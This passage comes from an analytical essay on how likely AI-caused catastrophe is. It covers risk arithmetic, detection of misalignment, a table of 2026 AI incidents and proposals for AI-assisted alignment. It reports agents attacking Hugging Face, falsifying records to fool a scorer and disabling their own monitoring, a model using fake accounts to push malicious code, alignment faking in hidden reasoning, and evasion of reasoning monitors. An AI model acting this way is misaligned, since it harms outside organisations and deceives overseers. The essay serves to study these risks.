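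The essay also offers a new argument against the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent changes the network itself, much as learning changes a brain, and people can often predict the results of learning. For example, children who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. One reader objected that being able to adjust every number in a network doesn't mean knowing what to adjust. The experiments with Claude support this objection, because thousands of examples of the right behaviour had surprisingly little effect until the researchers improved the reasoning in them.

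The Mechanize writers dispute MIRI's claim that humanity gets only one try. They describe a long stage between a helpless machine and an all-powerful one. Microsoft is at a similar stage, since nobody could easily switch the company off but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect people to find and repair AI's faults while it passes through this stage, as OpenAI did between its first GPT model and GPT-5.

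At least one fault has been slow to fix. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting rewards. A reader cited this to show that MIRI deserves no special credit for predicting that AI would exploit its instructions. But the problem remains 28 years later. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Developers have made cheating much rarer in some models, which is the kind of progress the essay predicts. Whether they can finish fixing the problem in time depends on how long the middle stretch lasts.

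### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there will be plenty of time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They treat inventing new methods, building useful products and getting ordinary organisations to adopt them as separate stages. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt them around the new machines, which took about forty years. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

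Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that even an extremely intelligent AI may control nothing until people put it in charge of something, and that people will first want to see it perform reliably in less important work. They therefore regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as very speculative, and they recommend making institutions more resilient instead of planning around a single superintelligent opponent.

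A reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* put the chance that any one person or AI would come to dominate all the others within ten years below 0.001 percent, because the richest person alive owns wealth equal to about half a percent of the value of all listed companies. Another reader answered that early humans were cleverer than other animals for a very long time before they came to dominate the planet. Wealth is also a poor measure of what an AI could gain by hacking other people's computers.

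By late 2026, AI had advanced much faster than many sceptics expected and had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise fixes for the same alignment faults that AI agents worked on, and the best of the agents' methods beat the researchers'. Neither result refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim that impressive abilities take a long time to change the wider world.

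The results show a gap in their argument. AI research is itself a use of AI, and it faces few of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital. A company can give its own researchers a new model on the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator's approval or rebuilding a factory. An intelligence explosion could be well under way inside a few companies while most offices are still learning to use last year's products. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had put them in charge of anything. Slow adoption is a better reason to expect gradual economic change than to expect that people will be safe from AI systems that can take access nobody gave them.

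### Machines without a drive to dominate

LeCun bases his estimate of less than 0.01 percent on a different claim, that intelligence and the desire for power are separate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they descend from social animals that competed for rank and mates. Machines have no such ancestry, and nobody needs to give them an instinct for survival.

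The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that instrumental convergence would lead a machine to protect itself even without such an instinct, since a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead. LeCun answered that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports Russell on the first point, since the agents were only trying to get a better test result. LeCun can fairly reply that they stopped far short of seeking power for its own sake, and that a better-designed goal would have ruled the attack out. But his answer depends on designers being able to choose the goal. He has long argued that language models are a dead end and that engineers will write explicit objectives and limits into future machines. The most capable systems of 2026 still derive from language models, however, and their developers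 have to train safeguards into them with the same unreliable methods that produced the rest of their behaviour.

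## How the steps are combined into one number

Someone can be confident in every step of an argument and still doubt its conclusion, because the probabilities multiply. If disaster requires five independent steps, each 90 percent likely, the chance of all five is 59 percent (0.9⁵). For the total to exceed 75 percent, each step would have to be more than about 94.4 percent likely. Bentham's Bulldog multiplied lower probabilities in this way to reach an estimate of 2.6 percent. MIRI's staff reach 90 percent partly by asking instead how many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

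### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out a chain of premises and gave each a probability. Researchers have debated the chain ever since. It concerns AI that makes plans, understands what it could gain from power over people, and outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, such as science or military strategy. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

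| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
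| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | **5.1%** |

The two 40 percent figures reduce the total most. On the third premise, Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that a system would need fairly specific incentives to fake good behaviour. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might still regain control after damage on that scale.

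In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises much more likely to be true, but treating both as certain raises the original total only to 9.9 percent. Faster progress may also make the later premises more likely, but getting above 75 percent with this chain of premises still requires disagreeing with Carlsmith about alignment and about people's ability to recover from failures.

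Carlsmith considered his estimates rough. When he used low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also called the total a lower bound, because disaster could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He added only a percentage point or two for such cases.

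In the discussion under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), MIRI's Rob Bensinger said he thought the report's 5 percent estimate was far too confident, because it means 95 percent confidence that there won't be a catastrophe. He acknowledged that high confidence that something won't happen can be reasonable if enough unlikely things would have to happen first. Carlsmith replied that people who refuse to split up a claim may not notice how much it requires.

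### The multiple stage fallacy

Bensinger suspected that Carlsmith had made a mistake that Yudkowsky had named years earlier. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an example from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

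Yudkowsky blamed this kind of result on several errors. People tend to give a later step the probability it has today, instead of the probability it would have if the earlier steps had already happened. For example, a candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than the forecaster believed. Even people who know this adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. People also forget that other paths may lead to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps.

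The first error could easily affect Carlsmith's fifth premise. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has proved hard, tests have missed the problem and earlier warnings have failed to prevent it. A world like that is less likely than today's to recover. Carlsmith later said he was thinking of revising the premise for this reason. Doubling its probability to 80 percent would double his total to about 10 percent.

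Silver's forecast is weak evidence that the method usually fails, because Yudkowsky picked it after it had gone wrong. One reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used such chains all the time. Gregory Lewis, who also makes forecasts, said in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft that the chains help because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Multiplying the probabilities is always valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, but people make mistakes in choosing the numbers.

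In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares showed how much the way an argument is divided into steps can matter. He first used a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, gave the steps 85, 95 and 95 percent, and got a total of 77 percent. He then guessed numbers for all six of Carlsmith's premises and got 69 percent. His beliefs about AI had not changed, but one total was above 75 percent and the other was below it. Soares thought both were too low.

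He also calculated what happens when people give every step about 50 percent because that seems reasonable. Six steps give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method. However, Carlsmith's three-step version also gives about 5 percent (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2). He deliberately made the two versions agree, so this isn't an independent check, but it shows that he wasn't simply assigning 50 percent to each step.

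Carlsmith answered that some outcomes are unlikely because they really do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. He added that if a hidden cause links several steps, a good argument makes that cause a separate premise. He thought he and Soares differed mainly because he took the optimistic answer seriously on many questions where Soares was more than 90 percent sure of the pessimistic one. The numbers support this explanation, since changing the number of steps moved Soares's total by 8 points, while replacing Carlsmith's three probabilities with Soares's moves the total by more than 70.

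### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask how humanity might survive. They compare its defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but humanity survives if any one of them blocks the threat. Their sample calculations use imaginary people with different views, and each percentage is the chance that a route to survival works if the ones above it have failed.

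| Route to survival | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment: AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous AI | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
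| **AI destroys humanity** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

Even the pessimist, who gives every route to survival only a 10 percent chance, puts the probability of extinction below 75 percent. Someone who rates the four routes equally would have to give each less than about a 7 percent chance to go above 75 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each route between 5 and 25 percent, which puts the probability of extinction between 32 and 81 percent (they give the lower figure as 24, which is a slip).

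They themselves argue only that the risk is at least 5 percent, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence in particular routes to survival. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance must still give alignment or oversight more than a 75 percent chance of working if neither plateau happens, to keep the total risk below 5 percent.

These figures cover a few thousand years. The philosophers define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count the loss of political control alone. The long period makes survival harder, especially survival through oversight, because small risks add up and each new ability may for a while be more than safety methods can handle. A scientific barrier that lasts until 2100 would be enough for survival in an estimate that ends in 2100,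 but not in theirs.

Starting from ways to survive doesn't in itself raise the estimate. Each of Carlsmith's premises, if false, is a way to survive, and the multiplication stays the same. Someone who gives each of the four routes an even chance of working gets a 6.25 percent chance that they all fail, which is close to Carlsmith's result. But sceptics now have to say which route they expect to work, whereas with Carlsmith's list they need only doubt a few of the steps.

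### When the routes fail together

Suppose that each of four routes to survival has a 90 percent chance of failing. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 66 percent. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 90 percent. If no two routes ever work in the same future, it is 60 percent, because the four 10 percent chances of survival add up to 40 percent.

The numbers in the philosophers' table already allow for such links, as long as people estimate each route's chance of failure by assuming that the earlier routes have failed. Someone might start with a 90 percent chance of failure for the first route and raise it to 93, 95 and 97 percent for the others, because each failure makes the next more likely. The chance that all four routes fail would then be 77 percent.

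Links of this kind are plausible. Cappelen and colleagues note that an AI in conflict with people over resources would be harder both to align and to oversee. But the failure of one safeguard can also make another more likely to succeed. In one of their scenarios, an AI able to destroy a small city appears in 2030, and a safety device stops it. Nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the device had failed in 2030, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. Someone who expects disasters to prompt bans should therefore assign a higher probability to a ban if other safeguards have failed.

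### When survival needs many things

Soares believes that Carlsmith should have listed the requirements for survival instead of those for disaster. In his review, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone unsure about these might give them probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which Soares said were not his own estimates. If all three are necessary, multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival and a 77.5 percent chance of disaster, although none of the three numbers is pessimistic.

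Soares, posting as So8res (2022), gave a much longer list of what has to go right in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. A leading organisation has to know a way of using AI that would prevent disaster and have enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and the technology must not leak to a less careful group. Failure at any of several points could be enough to cause disaster, so Soares regards disaster as the default and puts its probability above 90 percent within our lifetimes.

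This argument can go wrong in the same way as Silver's forecast. Suppose survival requires ten things, each with an 80 percent chance. Humanity's chance of surviving is 11 percent if the ten are independent, but 80 percent if one shared cause decides them all. Soares accepts that his requirements are linked, mainly through people's general competence, and that a longer list can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. But he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and cites the American government's early response to COVID-19. His estimate therefore depends much more on his judgement of people's competence than on the length of his list.

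A long list of requirements can also make people overlook ways of doing without some of them. One reader objected that Soares assumed an early hostile AI would win. Another said he had left out the possibilities of slow progress and of an accident that leads to a huge effort to prevent the next one. Karnofsky's "Success without dignity" is largely about how humanity could survive without meeting most of the conditions on such a list. Soares agrees that very good technical solutions might make up for poor management or cooperation between countries, so the items are not all strictly necessary.

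### Replies to the philosophers

Leonard Dung pointed out a similar omission in the philosophers' list. Humanity might also survive if aligned AI systems restrain the misaligned ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this as a fifth route and agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. If this route has a 10 percent chance of working after the other four fail, the hesitant pessimist's highest estimate falls from 81 to 73 percent, which is below the 75 percent threshold.

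They doubted that they had missed much else. They wrote that someone guessing whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and will rarely be surprised by a reason outside the list. But people know a lot about why guests stay at home, whereas nobody has watched a civilisation survive superintelligence, so an unlisted route to survival or an unlisted danger is a more serious possibility here.

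Rory Svarc argued that AI could have goals that conflict with people's without destroying humanity, just as rival countries usually coexist. Cappelen and colleagues answered that countries deter each other because they have comparable power, which people might lack against a superintelligence. This dispute could change the result much more than adding a fifth route would. If the pessimist accepted Svarc's argument and raised the estimate for alignment from 10 to 50 percent, the total would fall from 66 to 36 percent.

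Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred thought that anger over lost jobs might lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues replied that such anger has usually delayed automation without stopping it, and that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another. Kate Vredenburgh's objection would raise the estimate, because it concerns futures in which people survive in misery for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues conceded that their definition excludes such futures, but they doubted that an AI competing for resources would take almost everything and then stop.

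### How far structure alone can go

Restructuring the calculation raised Soares's estimate from 69 to 77 percent without any change in beliefs about AI. Treating four likely failures as linked rather than independent can raise an estimate from 66 to 90 percent. But both estimates were already close to 75 percent, and linking the premises could not by itself raise Carlsmith's above that threshold. Even if his six figures were separate probabilities and the premises were linked as closely as possible, the total could not exceed the smallest figure, 40 percent.

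Moderate probabilities for each step combine to an extinction risk above 75 percent only when survival requires several things at once, as in Soares's example with 50, 75 and 60 percent. Whether it does is an empirical question. A single success might be enough if one aligned AI could restrain all the others, but every developer has to succeed if any misaligned superintelligence would be fatal. In that second case, if each developer independently had a 90 percent chance of getting alignment right, humanity's chance of survival would be 35 percent with ten developers and 23 percent with fourteen.

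## Whether misalignment would be detected in time

Most estimates below 75 percent depend partly on people detecting dangerous aims in an AI while it is still too weak to win a conflict. Moderates expect such aims to show early because abilities usually grow gradually. A system would try to lie or resist correction before it was good at either, and some of its first attempts would visibly fail. Pessimists think this stops being true once an AI is able to take over, because it could also work out that people were watching it, and a scheming AI would behave well until it no longer needed to. If humanity gets only one try at aligning such a system, it has to learn what it can from earlier, weaker ones.

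Pessimists add that people could notice an AI system's dangerous aims and still fail to stop it. Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of noticing the aims in time, and then a 50 percent chance of removing them or shutting the system down. They would prevent disaster only 40 percent of the time.

### Testing how a model behaves

Before releasing a model, developers put it in situations where it could misbehave and watch what it does. In simulations of this kind, Anthropic researchers found agents secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later outcomes. The researchers called these early warning signs. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly.

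A model that hides its sabotage is harder to detect, especially if it can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and safe models always pass the test. If dangerous models pass 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 50 percent to 9 percent. If they recognise most tests and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers it only to 47 percent. Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

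A model can recognise a test without scheming, and doing so can make it look worse than it is, because it may do something harmful if it thinks no real person can get hurt. When Anthropic recreated one of its 2026 security incidents as a simulation, two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful in a real system, or they might have found a reason to call that a simulation too.

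Developers can also screen data for problems before training. To test how reliable such screening is, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed Claude to write data that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded. Data can therefore pass a safety check and still be harmful, though the study doesn't show that this happens often with ordinary data, because Claude was following instructions and could practise against the screen.

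### Reading a model's reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it or have another AI read it. This has exposed deception that was not visible in the models' answers. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers asked a model about its goals. The model gave a friendly, reassuring answer, but wrote in its hidden reasoning that its real goal was to maximise reward. It pretended to be aligned in half of its responses even to such simple questions. Hubinger pointed out that nobody had trained it to do so.

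Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while the model writes down its important thoughts. Lindsey expects the method to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking internally, and he notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quoted, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If developers penalise suspicious thoughts, a model might learn to leave them out of its written reasoning rather than stop having them. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning.

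### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network, which in principle lets them check a model's reasoning without relying on what it writes. One of Anthropic's tools translates that activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. If such tools worked well, they would be the best defense against a scheming AI, since it would have to disguise its internal activity as well as its output.

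Methods for reading a model's internal activity do not yet work that well. The translation tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic's investigators trusted it less than the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting those. But those are also the two kinds of evidence that a dishonest model could most easily fake. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on internal activity in production, but that they are not reliable enough to be a primary defence.

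His team used to aim to fully understand how networks work, and now gives priority to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Tools that give only a partial understanding of a network may still be enough to detect a lie, just as a doctor can detect a fever without understanding every process in the body.

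### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI systems did serious damage outside their tests, and how people discovered the damage is some of the best available evidence about detecting misalignment.

| Incident | What the AI did | Who noticed, and when | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company's servers | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13; OpenAI linked the attack to its own systems on July 20 | Frequent attempts to deceive automated checks, few to deceive people |
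| Three Claude intrusions | Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests | Anthropic, in a review of old records that it disclosed on July 30 | None found |
| Fourth Claude intrusion, January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did the same | Anthropic, in August | None found |
| British test of Claude Mythos 5 | The model exceeded the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations | The UK AI Security Institute, which published a report on August 4 | Fake accounts, used to deceive a real developer |
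| OpenAI's monitoring cases | Agents weakened the company's safety monitoring | OpenAI, which described the cases on October 20 | One agent falsely denied what it had done |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised board. Of the 533 agents active there before the attack, more than 90 percent took part in it, although many wrote that it was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical.

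Much of the concealment was an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI had not set up an automated scorer to read the record of the agents' actions, but the agents believed there was one and looked for ways to falsify the record. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small and obvious trials. The agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but very rarely about how to keep people from noticing them. The clearest attempts to mislead people were innocent-sounding labels on malicious files and requests.

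The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, and the investigators aren't sure why. The agents may have assumed that the scorer would not look at it. None of them reported the attack to a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered reporting misconduct. One thought that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anybody.

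Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. According to breached.company (2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20 and told the public the next day. By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out, most had already stopped, largely because many of their runs had ended on July 12 for reasons the investigators could not determine. Detection therefore did little to limit this attack.

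Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three intrusions that the company had found in its own records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the intrusion from January, which Anthropic didn't find until August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

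In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's live database. The public library hosting the package removed it within an hour. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as an explanation. By September the company thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its statements.

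Anthropic's researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and those copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described its surroundings as real in response to only about 1 percent of the evidence. When the researchers asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time, and 27 percent when told that nobody supervising it would see the answer. Anthropic found no proof that Mythos 5 was knowingly lying, and no attempt to hide evidence of what it had done. The company concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

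Self-deception of this kind can mislead a monitor, just as lying can. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It caught the other incidents. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but Anthropic did not have them in place when the incidents occurred. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

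The British case involved more deliberate deception. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and intentionally left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the test in about a fifth of the runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used false identities to press a real developer to approve harmful code. The deception targeted a stranger rather than the model's supervisors, but deceiving supervisors would take much the same skills.

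OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Two cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring are more worrying for detection. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do this. OpenAI thought excessive persistence might explain this, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

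### Caught because detection works, or because they were clumsy

Moderates can find considerable encouragement in this record. The agents at OpenAI wrote down their plans, including plans to falsify evidence, and three outsiders reconstructed most of them in under a week. Wijk and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that much worse concealment went unnoticed. The falsified entries they found were crude, and a method that left no trace would have been far more advanced. If agents had been close to such a method, some half-successful attempts should have turned up, and none did. This is a specific case of the moderates' general argument, since it assumes that skill at hiding improves gradually enough for people to see the intermediate stages.

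Pessimists reply that people can only count the failures they caught. Suppose monitors catch 90 percent of clumsy misbehaviour and 5 percent of carefully hidden misbehaviour. If there are ten clumsy cases, they will find about nine. If there are also ten carefully hidden cases, there is a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that they will find none of those, and the record will look the same as if there were no hidden cases. A list of known incidents can therefore show that AI misbehaves, but it is poor evidence of how much misbehaviour people miss.

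In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the attack matched the pessimists' predictions on more levels than he had considered possible. He also quotes Greenblatt's main conclusion, that people have no good way to understand or oversee what large groups of AI agents are doing. The investigation illustrates the difficulty, because the transcripts were too long to read and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of the same model had made up about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' conduct too charitably. They didn't find it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

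Both sides can accept that neither investigation found scheming in the strict sense. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that cheated to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Christiano had long thought that training AI systems to maximise reward could lead them to "cover up their tracks", and the OpenAI agents tried to do that against a scorer. An agent that would deceive a scorer to get a reward might also deceive a person, but only if it had some reason to think the person stood in its way. Most of these agents seem hardly to have considered people. That makes them easier to catch than the AI in the pessimists' argument, so the failure to catch them sooner is more embarrassing.

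### Whether noticing leads to a repair

The record supports the pessimists more clearly on whether problems are fixed than on whether they are detected. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Either nobody noticed for two months, which would be a failure of detection, or somebody noticed and the behaviour continued. The agents' misbehaviour also continued after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI says that by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

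When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement, but Anthropic had not identified a single root cause that it could remove. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also blames the company's own operational security and describes changes to containment and monitoring. Better containment might well have prevented these incidents, but it would not make the model less willing to cause them if it got out.

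A simple correction can quickly lose much of its effect. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 percent of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, so it could evidently follow the instruction. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in 40 percent.

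People can still study, retrain and switch off the systems that have these faults, so a repair that takes several attempts may be good enough. MIRI's argument concerns a system that would resist the second attempt. The incidents add to that argument by showing that the first attempt often fails even when the system doesn't resist it.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could plant deception in models to measure directly how often it is missed. One team would train some models to hide a harmful aim as well as they could, and a second team, without knowing which models these were, would try to find them. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, the moderates' reading of the incidents would be much more plausible. If its success rate fell with each generation, there would be reason to think that the known incidents involved only clumsy deception. Anthropic's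 January audit is a start, but it tested a model trained to sabotage overtly, which is easier to detect than one trained to hide its aim.

Companies could also test their detection methods by re-examining the enormous number of old transcripts they have stored, since tools for inspecting internal activity will probably improve. If a new tool found skilful deception in transcripts that earlier searches had cleared, it would show that the earlier methods had been missing the cases that matter most. Anthropic's two searches produced closely matching results, but both looked for signs that a model had reached the internet. They could have missed the same problems, such as a model quietly doing poor safety research inside its test environment.

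XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests. To help resolve this, Anthropic's researchers could alter the newer models' internal activity so that the models treat a test as real, as they have already done with an earlier model. If most of the improvement remained, training would be the better explanation. If it disappeared, the cause would mainly be better recognition of tests, and developers would know less about their newest models than they might conclude from the scores.

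Pessimists could accept good results from all three experiments and still reasonably expect a superintelligence to hide its aims better than anything tested so far. The dispute then depends on when AI systems would become better at hiding their aims than people are at detecting them. People might have years of useful warnings first if this happened only in systems far beyond human ability, but if it happened at about human level, the warnings of 2026 could be among the last they are able to recognize.

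## Whether AI could help to align and oversee its successors

People alone may soon be unable to detect dangerous aims in the most capable AI systems, but might manage it with help from other AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence and describes it as a chain.

The chain starts with Agent 0, a system about as capable as its developers, which they have tested thoroughly enough to believe that it isn't scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to train and test Agent 1, which is slightly more capable. Together they use all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers put Agent 1 to work, including on helping to assess Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the research at each step and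 eventually hand over most of it. When they have to check a system far more capable than they are, an AI only slightly less capable than that system has already studied it and can help them.

If AI could help to align and oversee its successors, MIRI's argument that humanity gets only one try would be weaker. Some system would still be the first able to take over, but people would have the help of an aligned AI almost as capable.

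### Reviewers, debaters and researchers

The simplest kind of help is an AI reviewer, which reads another model's reasoning, code or answers and reports problems to people. Companies already use such reviewers. A reviewer is useful only if it can recognise a problem and will report it. An older, weaker model is easier to trust to report problems but misses more of them, while a copy of the model under review understands the work better but may share that model's aims.

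Debate is a way to get useful feedback on work that people can't check themselves. *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or a scientific experiment, which a reader without the expertise can't improve by marking it good or bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. If one copy defends a thousand-page report, the other has a reason to find the report's worst mistake. The first must then defend that passage, and the dispute narrows to a point small enough for the judge to check. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

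Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what else debate relies on. The human judges must give good answers. Training must explore widely enough that a model can't do well while holding back its best arguments. Researchers also need a solution to obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that even an honest opponent can't find the false one. If all of this holds, Hilton and colleagues think debate would solve outer alignment, leaving inner alignment as a separate problem.

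The most ambitious kind of help is automated alignment research, in which AI agents invent and test alignment methods. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, each agent searched the literature, proposed a way to correct a fault such as deception, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The agents' methods beat those of experienced researchers. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results, so the agents seem not to have needed human guidance on this task.

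The researchers had chosen faults that public benchmarks already measured, partly because they considered such work safer to automate. They judged fixes by benchmark results, so an agent could not succeed merely by persuading a person. Much of alignment research has no such benchmarks.

### Whether the first helper can be trusted

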